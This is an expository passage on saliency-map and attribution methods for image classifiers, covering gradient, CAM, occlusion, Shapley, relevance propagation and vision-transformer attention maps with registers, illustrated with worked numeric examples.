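Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference using two classes with bell-shaped distributions, and the two features above can illustrate their explanation. When features vary independently, the most accurate linear classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. The conspicuous feature gets a weight of 1/1 = 1, and the faint one gets 0.1/0.01 = 10. These weights are also the gradient, so a picture of the gradient would consist almost entirely of the faint feature, even though the visible difference between the classes is ten times larger in the conspicuous one.

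In their model, robust training acts roughly like adding a constant to each variance. If the constant is 1, the weights become 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.1. The gradient now points in nearly the same direction as the difference between the classes. The angle between them falls from 79 degrees to about 6.

The robust classifier has a clearer gradient but is less accurate on unaltered data, where it is right 85% of the time, compared with 92% for the first classifier. If an attacker can shift both features by 0.2, the robust classifier's accuracy falls to 78% and the first classifier's to 44%.

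Each gradient describes its own classifier exactly. The robust classifier's gradient is easier to read because that classifier uses a feature people can see, while the ordinary classifier gives the faint feature ten times the weight. Ilyas and colleagues therefore warn against explanation methods that smooth away the speckle to make a map look sensible, since this can hide features the network uses.

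## How saliency maps are computed

The gradient is the simplest of many ways to score an image's pixels. A classifier outputs one number per class, but a 224-by-224 saliency map needs 50,176 scores, one per pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that infinitely many sets of scores could account for the same output, so every attribution method needs extra assumptions to choose one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a map means little unless its users know those assumptions.

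### Two parts, either of which is enough

Suppose a classifier recognises cars by two parts, a wheel and a headlight. Let x₁ be how visible the wheel is, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and x₂ the same for the headlight. The output for "car" is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The function f is 1 for a photograph showing both parts, at (1, 1), and 0 for one showing neither, at (0, 0). With only one part, f is still 1, because each part is enough by itself. Adding the second part therefore leaves f unchanged, an effect called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same function to show where several attribution methods go wrong.

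### Gradient methods

The **plain gradient** measures how fast the output changes as a pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose weights directly give each pixel's influence. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given picture it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Each pixel has three colour values, so the researchers kept the largest absolute value among the three:

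M(i, j) = the largest |∂f/∂x(i, j, c)| over the colour channels c

In the car example, f is flat around (1, 1), so the gradient is (0, 0). If both parts were faint, at (0.2, 0.2), the gradient would be (1, 1). The plain gradient therefore typically fails by giving a low score to a feature that the classifier has detected much more strongly than it needs to.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear classifier with no constant term, these products add up to the output. For the car, the products are again (0, 0). A small change in the input can also make the score jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). Raising x from 9.99 to 10.01 raises the score from 0 to 10.01, but raises the unit's output only from 0 to 0.01.

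**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise added:

score = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ε, over random noise ε

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input removes much of the speckle from a gradient map. In the car example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each part pushes the total below 1 in about 8% of copies. The gradient is (1, 1) in those copies, so the average scores are about (0.08, 0.08). With a standard deviation of 0.2, they are about (0.0002, 0.0002). The user chooses the noise level, and nothing in the classifier determines it. Sarpong and Commey note that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, so the map describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the answer. Some versions average the gradients' absolute values instead, so the map isn't the gradient of any smoothed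 classifier.

**Integrated Gradients** gets past the flat region by starting from a baseline, a picture x′ that stands for the absence of anything to see. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the picture:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1

For the car, the line runs through the points (α, α). The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5 and (0, 0) afterwards, so each part scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0). This property, called completeness, holds for every picture because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

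In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total. Completeness guarantees only that total, and a curved path between the same two pictures would divide it among the pixels differently. The straight line also passes through dimmed photographs unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

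**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass itself. Let z be a ReLU's input in the forward pass and r the signal that comes back to it from later layers. The three rules in use are

ordinary gradient: pass r back if z > 0, otherwise 0

deconvolutional network: pass r back if r > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: pass r back if z > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation drops negative signals, which produces clean, sharp images of the patterns that raise the output through positive connections. It also misses any feature that works by suppressing a unit. For example, the car function can be built from one ReLU as f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where the parts raise the output by suppressing the ReLU. At (0.2, 0.2), the ordinary gradient is (1, 1), but the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and both parts score 0.

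### Activation methods

Class activation mapping (CAM) asks which positions in the last convolutional layer contributed to a class's logit. It needs a network that averages each unit's activations over the whole picture and then computes the logit as a weighted sum of the averages. If Aₖ(i, j) is unit k's activation at a position and wₖ is the unit's weight for the class, the map is

M(i, j) = Σ wₖ Aₖ(i, j), summed over all units k

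The logit is the average of this map over all positions, plus a constant. For example, a layer might have a 2-by-2 grid and two units. A wheel unit with weight 2 has an activation of 4 at the bottom left, and a handlebar unit with weight −1 has an activation of 4 at the top left. Both activations are 0 elsewhere. The map for "car" is then 8 at the bottom left, −4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its average is 1. Most displays set negative values to zero, so the viewer can't see that the handlebar lowered the logit for "car".

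Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without that final averaging. It estimates each unit's weight as the gradient of the logit with respect to the unit's activations, averaged over positions:

αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

For a network that CAM can handle, αₖ is wₖ divided by the number of positions, so the CAM and Grad-CAM maps have the same pattern. For other networks the averaging can mislead, because a unit that helps the class at the top of the picture and hurts it equally at the bottom gets a weight of zero. Saturation is also a problem. If the wheel and the headlight were two units feeding the car function, both gradients would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank.

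Class activation maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer has low spatial resolution. In a typical network, this layer has 7 by 7 positions for a 224-pixel picture, so each score covers a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in published maps come from enlarging this grid of 49 scores. The location of the evidence is even less certain than the grid suggests, because the receptive field behind each position is much wider than its square. An earlier layer would give finer maps, but its units detect simpler things that many classes share. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes the last layer as the conventional compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

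Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it therefore misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

### Removal methods

The most direct approach is to remove part of the picture and run the classifier again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered one portion of the image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. The score of a region R under **occlusion** is

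score(R) = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

Covering either the wheel or the headlight alone leaves f at 1, so both score 0, but covering them together lowers f by 1. A map made with squares too small to hide both parts at once can therefore miss a strong effect that would appear with a larger square. Occlusion also requires running the classifier once per position, or 196 times for a 14-by-14 grid.

**RISE** covers many regions at once, at random. It draws small grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them into smooth masks m₁ to m_N, and multiplies the picture by each. With q as the average value of a mask, the score of pixel p is

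score(p) = (1 / (N · q)) Σ f(x · mₙ) mₙ(p), summed over the masks

For masks of plain zeros and ones, this is roughly the average output among the masks that leave p visible. Suppose each part of the car picture stays visible half the time. Whenever the wheel is visible, f is 1, so the wheel scores 1, and so does the headlight. A patch of empty sky scores 0.75, because at least one of the two useful parts is visible in three quarters of the masks. RISE scores therefore only make sense relative to each other. With too few masks, the sky can score higher by chance, if most of the masks that show it also show the wheel.

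**Shapley values** come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. The features enter the picture one at a time, and each earns the change in output at the moment it enters. Its score is its average earnings over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. If the wheel is added first, it gets 1 and the headlight gets 0. The other order reverses these values, so each feature scores 0.5 on average.

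Shapley values are complete, like Integrated Gradients, and treat interchangeable features equally. They are hard to compute exactly because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. A picture cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ sets, so programs estimate the values from a small sample of feature orders, which introduces some error.

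### Relevance methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. A unit j that holds relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σ aₖwₖⱼ) ] Rⱼ, summed over the units j that i feeds into

where aᵢ is an input's activation, wᵢⱼ its weight, and the inner sum runs over all of unit j's inputs k. The total stays the same from layer to layer as long as the constants in the network take no share.

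The rule produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1.01 and −1.00, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 101 and −100. A common fix adds a small number ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to about 9.2 and −9.1, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions.

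*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper from Shrikumar's group, showed that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as the ReLU is. This result leaves out numerical corrections such as ε and depends on how the rule treats constants.

Such details can change the scores in the car example. If f is computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the ReLU outputs 0 at (1, 1), so it contributes nothing and both parts score 0. A second network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes the same f for inputs of zero or more. At (1, 1), its ReLUs output 2 and 1, so they receive relevance 2 and −1. If only inputs take a share, the first ReLU passes 1 to each part and the second passes −0.5, so both parts score 0.5.

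Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect, because two networks that always give the same answers should get the same explanation. They call this requirement implementation invariance, and gradients satisfy it. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answers might disagree, since the two networks reach the same answers in different ways.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline back through the network instead of the output itself. When the car's two parts go from 0 to 1, the input to the ReLU in the first network falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the overall slope of 0.5, rather than the local slope of 0 that the gradient uses, and so assigns each part a contribution of 0.5.

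An ordinary relevance map shows where relevance ends up in the image but not which features it passed through. Concept relevance propagation pauses at a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero, and then continues backwards. For a car photograph, this could produce one map for a wheel detector and another for a headlight detector. Because the rules divide relevance in fixed proportions, the maps for all the units in a layer add up to the ordinary map. The map for a polysemantic unit is still hard to name.

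### What each score predicts

For the same car, these methods give scores of (0, 0), (0.08, 0.08), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), all of which are arithmetically correct. The gradient correctly shows that dimming the wheel slightly would not change the classifier's output, and occlusion correctly shows the same for painting the wheel out. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide between the two parts the drop of 1 in the output when both are removed.

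People make mistakes when they use a score to predict something it doesn't measure. Someone who reads the wheel's score of 0.5 as the drop in output from removing the wheel will be wrong, because the output stays at 1. Someone who adds up the two occlusion scores will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither part. If every car photograph showed both parts, the classifier's feature reliance would be zero for the wheel and zero for the headlight, but large for the pair.

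Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the point. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither has any effect while the other is 0. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

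Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and every removal method need a baseline value to represent a missing feature, and the choice of baseline can change the map completely. If the baseline for the car is (1, 0), a picture with the wheel but no headlight, both parts score 0 because the wheel is already present and adding the headlight doesn't change the output.

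Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for object recognition. They recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class, but warn that this isn't sufficient. A photograph of a microscope, altered very slightly by an attacker, could score zero for "elephant" but would still be a bad baseline, because the map would include traces of the microscope and the attack.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives any black pixel a score of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. A car's tyres are nearly black, so they would hardly show up on the map even if the classifier depended on them entirely. A uniform grey baseline causes the same problem for grey pixels, and a blurred copy of the picture causes it for smooth areas, which blurring barely changes. Expected gradients averages the scores over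 many baselines drawn from the training photographs, so no single colour automatically scores zero, but the result blends comparisons with many different scenes.

Occlusion measures how a classifier's output changes when part of the image is covered. Some of that change may come from the cover itself. A grey square on a snowy field adds four sharp edges, and a black disc might look like a tyre.

Filling the gap with something plausible avoids such artifacts but changes what the scores mean. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a picture shows a wheel and 0 otherwise, ignoring headlights, and that half of all pictures show both parts while the other half show neither. One way to calculate Shapley values fills in a hidden part at random, regardless of the visible part. In a picture showing both, the wheel then scores 0.5 and the headlight 0. The other way fills in what usually accompanies the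 visible part, so a visible headlight implies a wheel, and each part scores 0.25. The headlight gets half the credit, even though the classifier ignores it, because it predicts the wheel. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer, since random filling tests the classifier on combinations that never occur in real pictures.

### The class and the display

A saliency map explains the output for one class, so the same picture has a different map for each class. If the car classifier also has a "bicycle" class with the logit g = x₁ − x₂, a wheel counts for a bicycle and a headlight counts against it. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for "car" and (1, −1) for "bicycle". To explain why the classifier answered "car" instead of "bicycle", one can use the difference f − g. Its scores are (−0.5, 1.5), so the wheel counts against "car"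 in this comparison even though it supports "car" in the first map.

The map also depends on whether it explains the logit or the probability. The gradient of the car logit at (1, 1) is (0, 0). The softmax gives "car" a probability of about 73%, and the gradient of that probability is about (−0.2, 0.2), because a clearer wheel would raise the competing logit. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit when they generated pictures of a class, since a program can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores.

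How the scores are displayed then affects how much of this information a viewer sees. With absolute values, the bicycle map shows the wheel and the headlight at the same brightness, although one supports the answer and the other opposes it. The map also depends on how the colour channels are combined. If a pixel's three scores are 3, −3 and 0, adding them gives 0, but taking the largest absolute value gives 3. Many programs also stretch each map to fill the whole colour range, which makes a map of tiny scores look as strong as a map of large ones.

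The sign of a saliency score can be its most useful part. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and coloured positive scores green and negative ones red. Lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted the edges and interiors alike.

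### Learning to rank regions

Several recent methods optimise the map's score on a test instead of seeking a principled formula. The usual tests are deletion and insertion, which RISE introduced. Deletion masks the most salient patches first, as Kibria and Lafond did, and a lower average class probability is better. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and reveals the patches in the same order, so a higher average is better.

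Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a second network, called AHA, to produce maps that do well on both. Its loss is the deletion value minus the insertion value. Training needs a gradient, but sorting doesn't supply one, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and then suddenly flips it. The researchers therefore let each region occupy several ranks at once. They compare every region's score aᵢ with evenly spaced target values pⱼ, one for each rank:

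Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)² / τ

where τ controls how soft the ranking is. They raise e to the power of each entry, then rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn until each adds up to 1. (During training they also add random noise.) With two regions scored 0.9 and 0.6, targets of 1 and 0.5, and τ = 0.1, the first region gets 82% of the top rank and the second gets 18%. The first deletion step then covers the regions by those proportions. If the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, the split would be about 52% to 48%. The shares change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can improve the ranking.

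To save time during training, AHA ranks the squares of a grid, with 7 to 28 squares on a side, and tests 16 steps per picture. The grid's size and position vary randomly so that the network doesn't adapt to one layout. Once trained, AHA produces a full-resolution map in a single pass, and a few extra training steps on a picture can refine its map.

The researchers compared it with other methods on ViT-B/16, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and averaging over black, grey and blurred backgrounds. LeGrad, published in 2025, uses gradients with respect to a transformer's attention. TIS removes sets of patches and measures the effect, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each picture. These are the results for the class that the classifier predicted:

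| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

AHA is impressively fast, but its lead in the first two columns is partly due to having been trained on those measures. It wasn't trained on a third measure, the average percentage drop in the class's output when the map dims the rest of the picture. TIS did best on that one, with a drop of 11.2%, compared with 15.9% for AHA and 12.5% for AHA with refinement. The researchers acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality, and that every new classifier needs its own AHA.

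AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which Schinagl and colleagues count as a strength. However, AHA processes each image with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model that it leaves unchanged, so the crisp outlines may partly reflect what DINOv3 encodes about objects rather than what the classifier uses.

A ranking also contains less information than a set of scores. For the car, covering the wheel first and the headlight second gives the same deletion value as the reverse, so the loss is the same for either order. The loss does push a patch of empty sky to the bottom, but the ranking can't show that the wheel and headlight are interchangeable, or that either alone would have been enough.

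## Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer's attention weights can be displayed as a map that looks like a saliency map. Arranging the CLS token's weights for the 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid shows which patches that token drew on. The map comes directly from the network and takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't fully explain the classification, because the attention weight is only one of the things that determine what a patch contributes to it.

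### How attention works

A layer multiplies each token by three learned tables of weights, which give token i a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between one token's query and another's key sets the attention weight, and the value is the information passed on:

A(i, j) = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σ e^(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), summed over all tokens m

oᵢ = Σ A(i, j) vⱼ, summed over all tokens j

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by √d keeps the products in a moderate range. The first line is a softmax, so the weights in each token's row add to 1. Suppose a picture has two patches, and patch 1's scaled products are 1.39 with its own key and 0 with patch 2's key. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the patches' values are (1, 0) and (0, 5), patch 1 receives 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (0.8, 1).

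Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, with separate tables for each "head". ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one picture produces 144 grids of 197 by 197 weights, or about 5.6 million weights. The usual attention map uses 2,352 of these, averaging the CLS token's weights over the heads of the last layer.

The layer then adds the result to the token instead of replacing it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately and adds its own output. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes this as

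new token = old token + Σ (output of each head) + output of the MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

### What the weight leaves out

In the example, patch 2 has a quarter of patch 1's weight but contributes more because its value is larger. Whether either contribution matters depends on later layers. If the "cow" logit depends only on the first entry of the result and the "seal" logit only on the second, then only patch 1 contributes to the "cow" logit and only patch 2 to the "seal" logit, even though the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases.

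A map of the last layer also doesn't show what the CLS token collected in earlier layers and carried forward in the residual stream. By the last layer, the patch tokens also contain information from one another, so a large weight on a patch of bare floor may reflect something elsewhere in the picture, as with the "despair" entry that Han and colleagues found in CLIP.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a way to combine the layers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together. Take the two patches again, with weights

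A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

where each row shows what one patch takes in. Averaging with the identity, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], gives

[[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

and if a second layer has the same weights, the product is

[[0.83, 0.17], [0.34, 0.66]]

Rollout therefore attributes 17% of patch 1's final token to patch 2. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains such a figure as a sum over paths. Information from patch 2 can move to patch 1 in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), or it can stay in patch 2 in the first layer and move to patch 1 in the second (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08).

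The equal split is a convention, but it affects the result. Without the identity, the product would be [[0.72, 0.28], [0.56, 0.44]], and patch 2's token would seem to come more from patch 1 than from patch 2. In a real network, the right proportion depends on how large the heads' outputs are compared with the token they are added to.

Repeated averaging also makes the rows more alike. After twelve layers with these weights, rollout gives patch 1 a row of (0.67, 0.33) and patch 2 a row of (0.66, 0.34), so the map hardly depends on which token it is meant to explain.

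The same paper proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow between two points. For patch 1 in the two-layer example, this gives 1.0 and 0.2, nearly the same proportions as rollout. But the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens instead of the square, so pictures with 197 tokens require much more of it.

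Neither method uses the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of exchange through attention, not of how the tokens change, because rollout also leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation between steps. Rollout gives one map per image regardless of class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it can't show why the network answered "cow" instead of "seal".

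### Weighting attention by gradients

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf addressed these problems in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). Their method, as Schinagl and colleagues summarise it, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers and combines it with gradients. A simpler relative leaves out the relevance scores and replaces each layer's attention weights with

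E(i, j) = average over heads of max(0, A(i, j) × ∂f/∂A(i, j))

where f is the logit of the chosen class. It then adds the identity and combines the layers much as rollout does.

The attention formula shows what the gradient adds. Since oᵢ is a weighted sum of values, raising A(i, j) slightly changes oᵢ in the direction of vⱼ. If gᵢ is the gradient of the logit with respect to oᵢ, then

∂f/∂A(i, j) = gᵢ · vⱼ

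The gradient is small if the value is small or if later layers make little use of it, and it differs between classes. In the two-patch example, g is (1, 0) for "cow" and (0, 1) for "seal". The patches' scores match their actual contributions, which are (0.8, 0) for "cow" and (0, 1) for "seal".

This works perfectly because the logits in the example are linear. In a real network, saturation can leave the map blank, as it did with Grad-CAM's map of the car, and setting negative products to zero hides evidence against the class. Schinagl and colleagues add that methods based on attention may under-represent other parts of the network, such as the MLPs.

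Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the dictionary entries chosen by gradient preserved 82% of CLIP's logit with a correction for this noise and 52% without it. That experiment didn't test attention maps, but it suggests that relying on uncorrected gradients can lead to the wrong selections.

LeGrad uses the gradient itself as the score, without multiplying by the weight.

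### Outlines without labels

Interest in attention maps grew after *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO. DINO trains a transformer without labels by having it match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of the same picture. In the trained model's last layer, the CLS token's attention followed the outlines of objects, although nothing in training had marked where objects were.

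To measure this, researchers keep the patches with the largest weights, such as those that together hold 60% of the attention, and compare them with hand-drawn outlines. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap (intersection over union) of 45.9% for DINO on PASCAL VOC images, compared with 27.3% for a transformer trained on labels.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer. Several other networks trained without labels, including MAE, did about as well as DINO. CLIP and a network trained on labels did much worse in late layers, but the gap was smaller in early and middle layers. In CLIP's last layer, the patch tokens' attention also matched objects much better than the CLS token's did. A poor attention map from the last layer's CLS token therefore doesn't mean that the network fails to separate the object from its background.

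A good outline also doesn't mean better classification. In Caron and colleagues' comparison of small transformers, the one trained on labels reached 79.8% on ImageNet, while a linear classifier on DINO's activations reached 77.0%. DINO learned to produce these maps without classes, so they show how it gathers information about a picture but don't explain why a classifier built on it gives a particular answer.

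### Bright spots on empty background

DINO's successor, DINOv2, was better at most tasks, but its attention maps were less tidy, with a few isolated bright patches on plain background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed the problem when they tried to use DINOv2 with LOST, a program that finds objects by comparing patch features (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). With DINOv2's features, LOST located an object correctly in 35.3% of the pictures in one collection, compared with a published 61.9% with DINO's.

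The researchers found that the tokens at these spots had unusually large norms. A token's norm is its length as a vector, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the largest DINOv2, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These outliers became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them.

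The outliers mostly replaced patches that resembled their four neighbours, such as pieces of sky. To find out what they stored, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the largest model:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
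| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A token at a patch of empty sky encoded the type of aircraft far better than the token of an ordinary patch did, but it encoded its own position less well, and the patch's pixels were harder to reconstruct from it. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole picture.

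"Vision Transformers Need Registers" removed the outliers from the patches by training models with registers, a few blank tokens added to the input and discarded at the output. The large norms moved to the registers. One register was enough to clean up the maps, and the four normally used added less than 2% to the computation. With registers, DINOv2's score with LOST rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, and its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%.

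Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 but also found outliers in some small versions of other models, so size isn't decisive. Two transformers that process pictures at several resolutions behaved differently again. The team also found bright attention spots in DINOv2-Large whose tokens did not have high norms at the output. That exception may depend on where they measured the norms. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, report that the largest norms in this model drop in its last layer. That layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, while their norms are still high.

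### Registers without retraining

Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers in a version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to the MLP in layer 6. The outliers appeared after this MLP, and fewer than ten of its units were consistently very active at the affected patches. The researchers could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying each such unit's highest activation to the chosen patches and setting its activation to zero everywhere else. Doing the same with randomly chosen units had little effect.

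Adding one extra token filled with zeros and moving the outliers there gave DINOv2-Large clean attention maps without further training. Its LOST score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%.

Deleting the outliers by setting the responsible units to zero, without moving the activations elsewhere, lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network does rely on them. However, it may not use them for storage. Adding more registers or changing their starting values made little difference, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the registers' main role may be to hold large activations, which act as a nearly constant term in attention. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that giving a classifier the registers along with the CLS token didn't improve it. The probes show that outliers encode the class,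 but not that the network uses that information.

### Local detail in DINOv3

Registers don't guarantee that a patch token describes its own patch. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights and four registers, and the norms of its patch tokens remained stable. ImageNet accuracy improved throughout training, but after about 200,000 steps the patch tokens became less useful for identifying which pixels belong to which object. They grew more similar to the CLS token, and the tokens of unrelated patches grew more similar to one another.

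The researchers repaired this with Gram anchoring. The Gram matrix here has an entry for each pair of patches, not for each pair of units as in style transfer. If the rows of X are the patch tokens scaled to length 1, the additional loss is

‖X Xᵀ − X₀ X₀ᵀ‖²

where X₀ comes from an earlier stage of the same training run. The tokens can change as long as the similarities between them stay roughly as they were. Performance on detailed tasks recovered noticeably within 10,000 steps.

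Gram anchoring doesn't preserve every kind of local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that takes its target similarities from DINO. In a medium-sized transformer, the variant made it easier to match the same place across two views of a picture, but had mixed effects on how well probes could read a patch's appearance. In a larger one, it helped probes read appearance from deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

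These findings concern patch similarities rather than attention maps, but they affect how to read such maps. If a token no longer describes its own patch well, a large attention weight on it is weak evidence about the pixels there.

### Reading a bright patch

A bright patch of sky on an attention map might mean that the classifier relies on the sky, that the token there holds information about the aircraft, or that the CLS token attends to that token but takes in very little from it. Darcet and colleagues found signs of the last possibility in OpenCLIP, where the outliers were visible in the queries and keys but not in the values. Attention weights must add up to 1, so other tokens can put weight on a token whose value is near zero without taking in much information. This would also explain why deleting the outliers does harm, since the weight would then fall on patches whose values aren't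 near zero.

Removing the outliers from an attention map doesn't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't always make the map match objects better. When Jiang and colleagues used attention maps to mark objects in ImageNet pictures, moving the outliers to an extra token raised OpenCLIP's average overlap with the objects from 34.7% to 40.0%. But DINOv2 scored lower when trained with registers (33.9%) than without them (38.3%), although it classified more pixels correctly.

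Their most informative experiment used typographic attacks, in which writing on an object misleads CLIP. The attacks succeeded in 50.5% of pictures. When the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches containing the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text. In their tests on OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a patch that received an outlier also drew the CLS token's attention. An attention map of the edited CLIP would therefore probably highlight the writing even though it had almost stopped affecting the answer.

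## Testing whether a saliency map shows what the model uses

For an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a classifier depended on, so researchers have no correct map to compare a saliency map with. Instead, they change the network, the picture or the training data and check whether the map responds as a faithful one should. Every test assumes something about how a faithful map would respond, and some well-known conclusions look weaker once that assumption is examined.

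### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a trained network's saliency map should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, from the layer that computes the logits back to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others.

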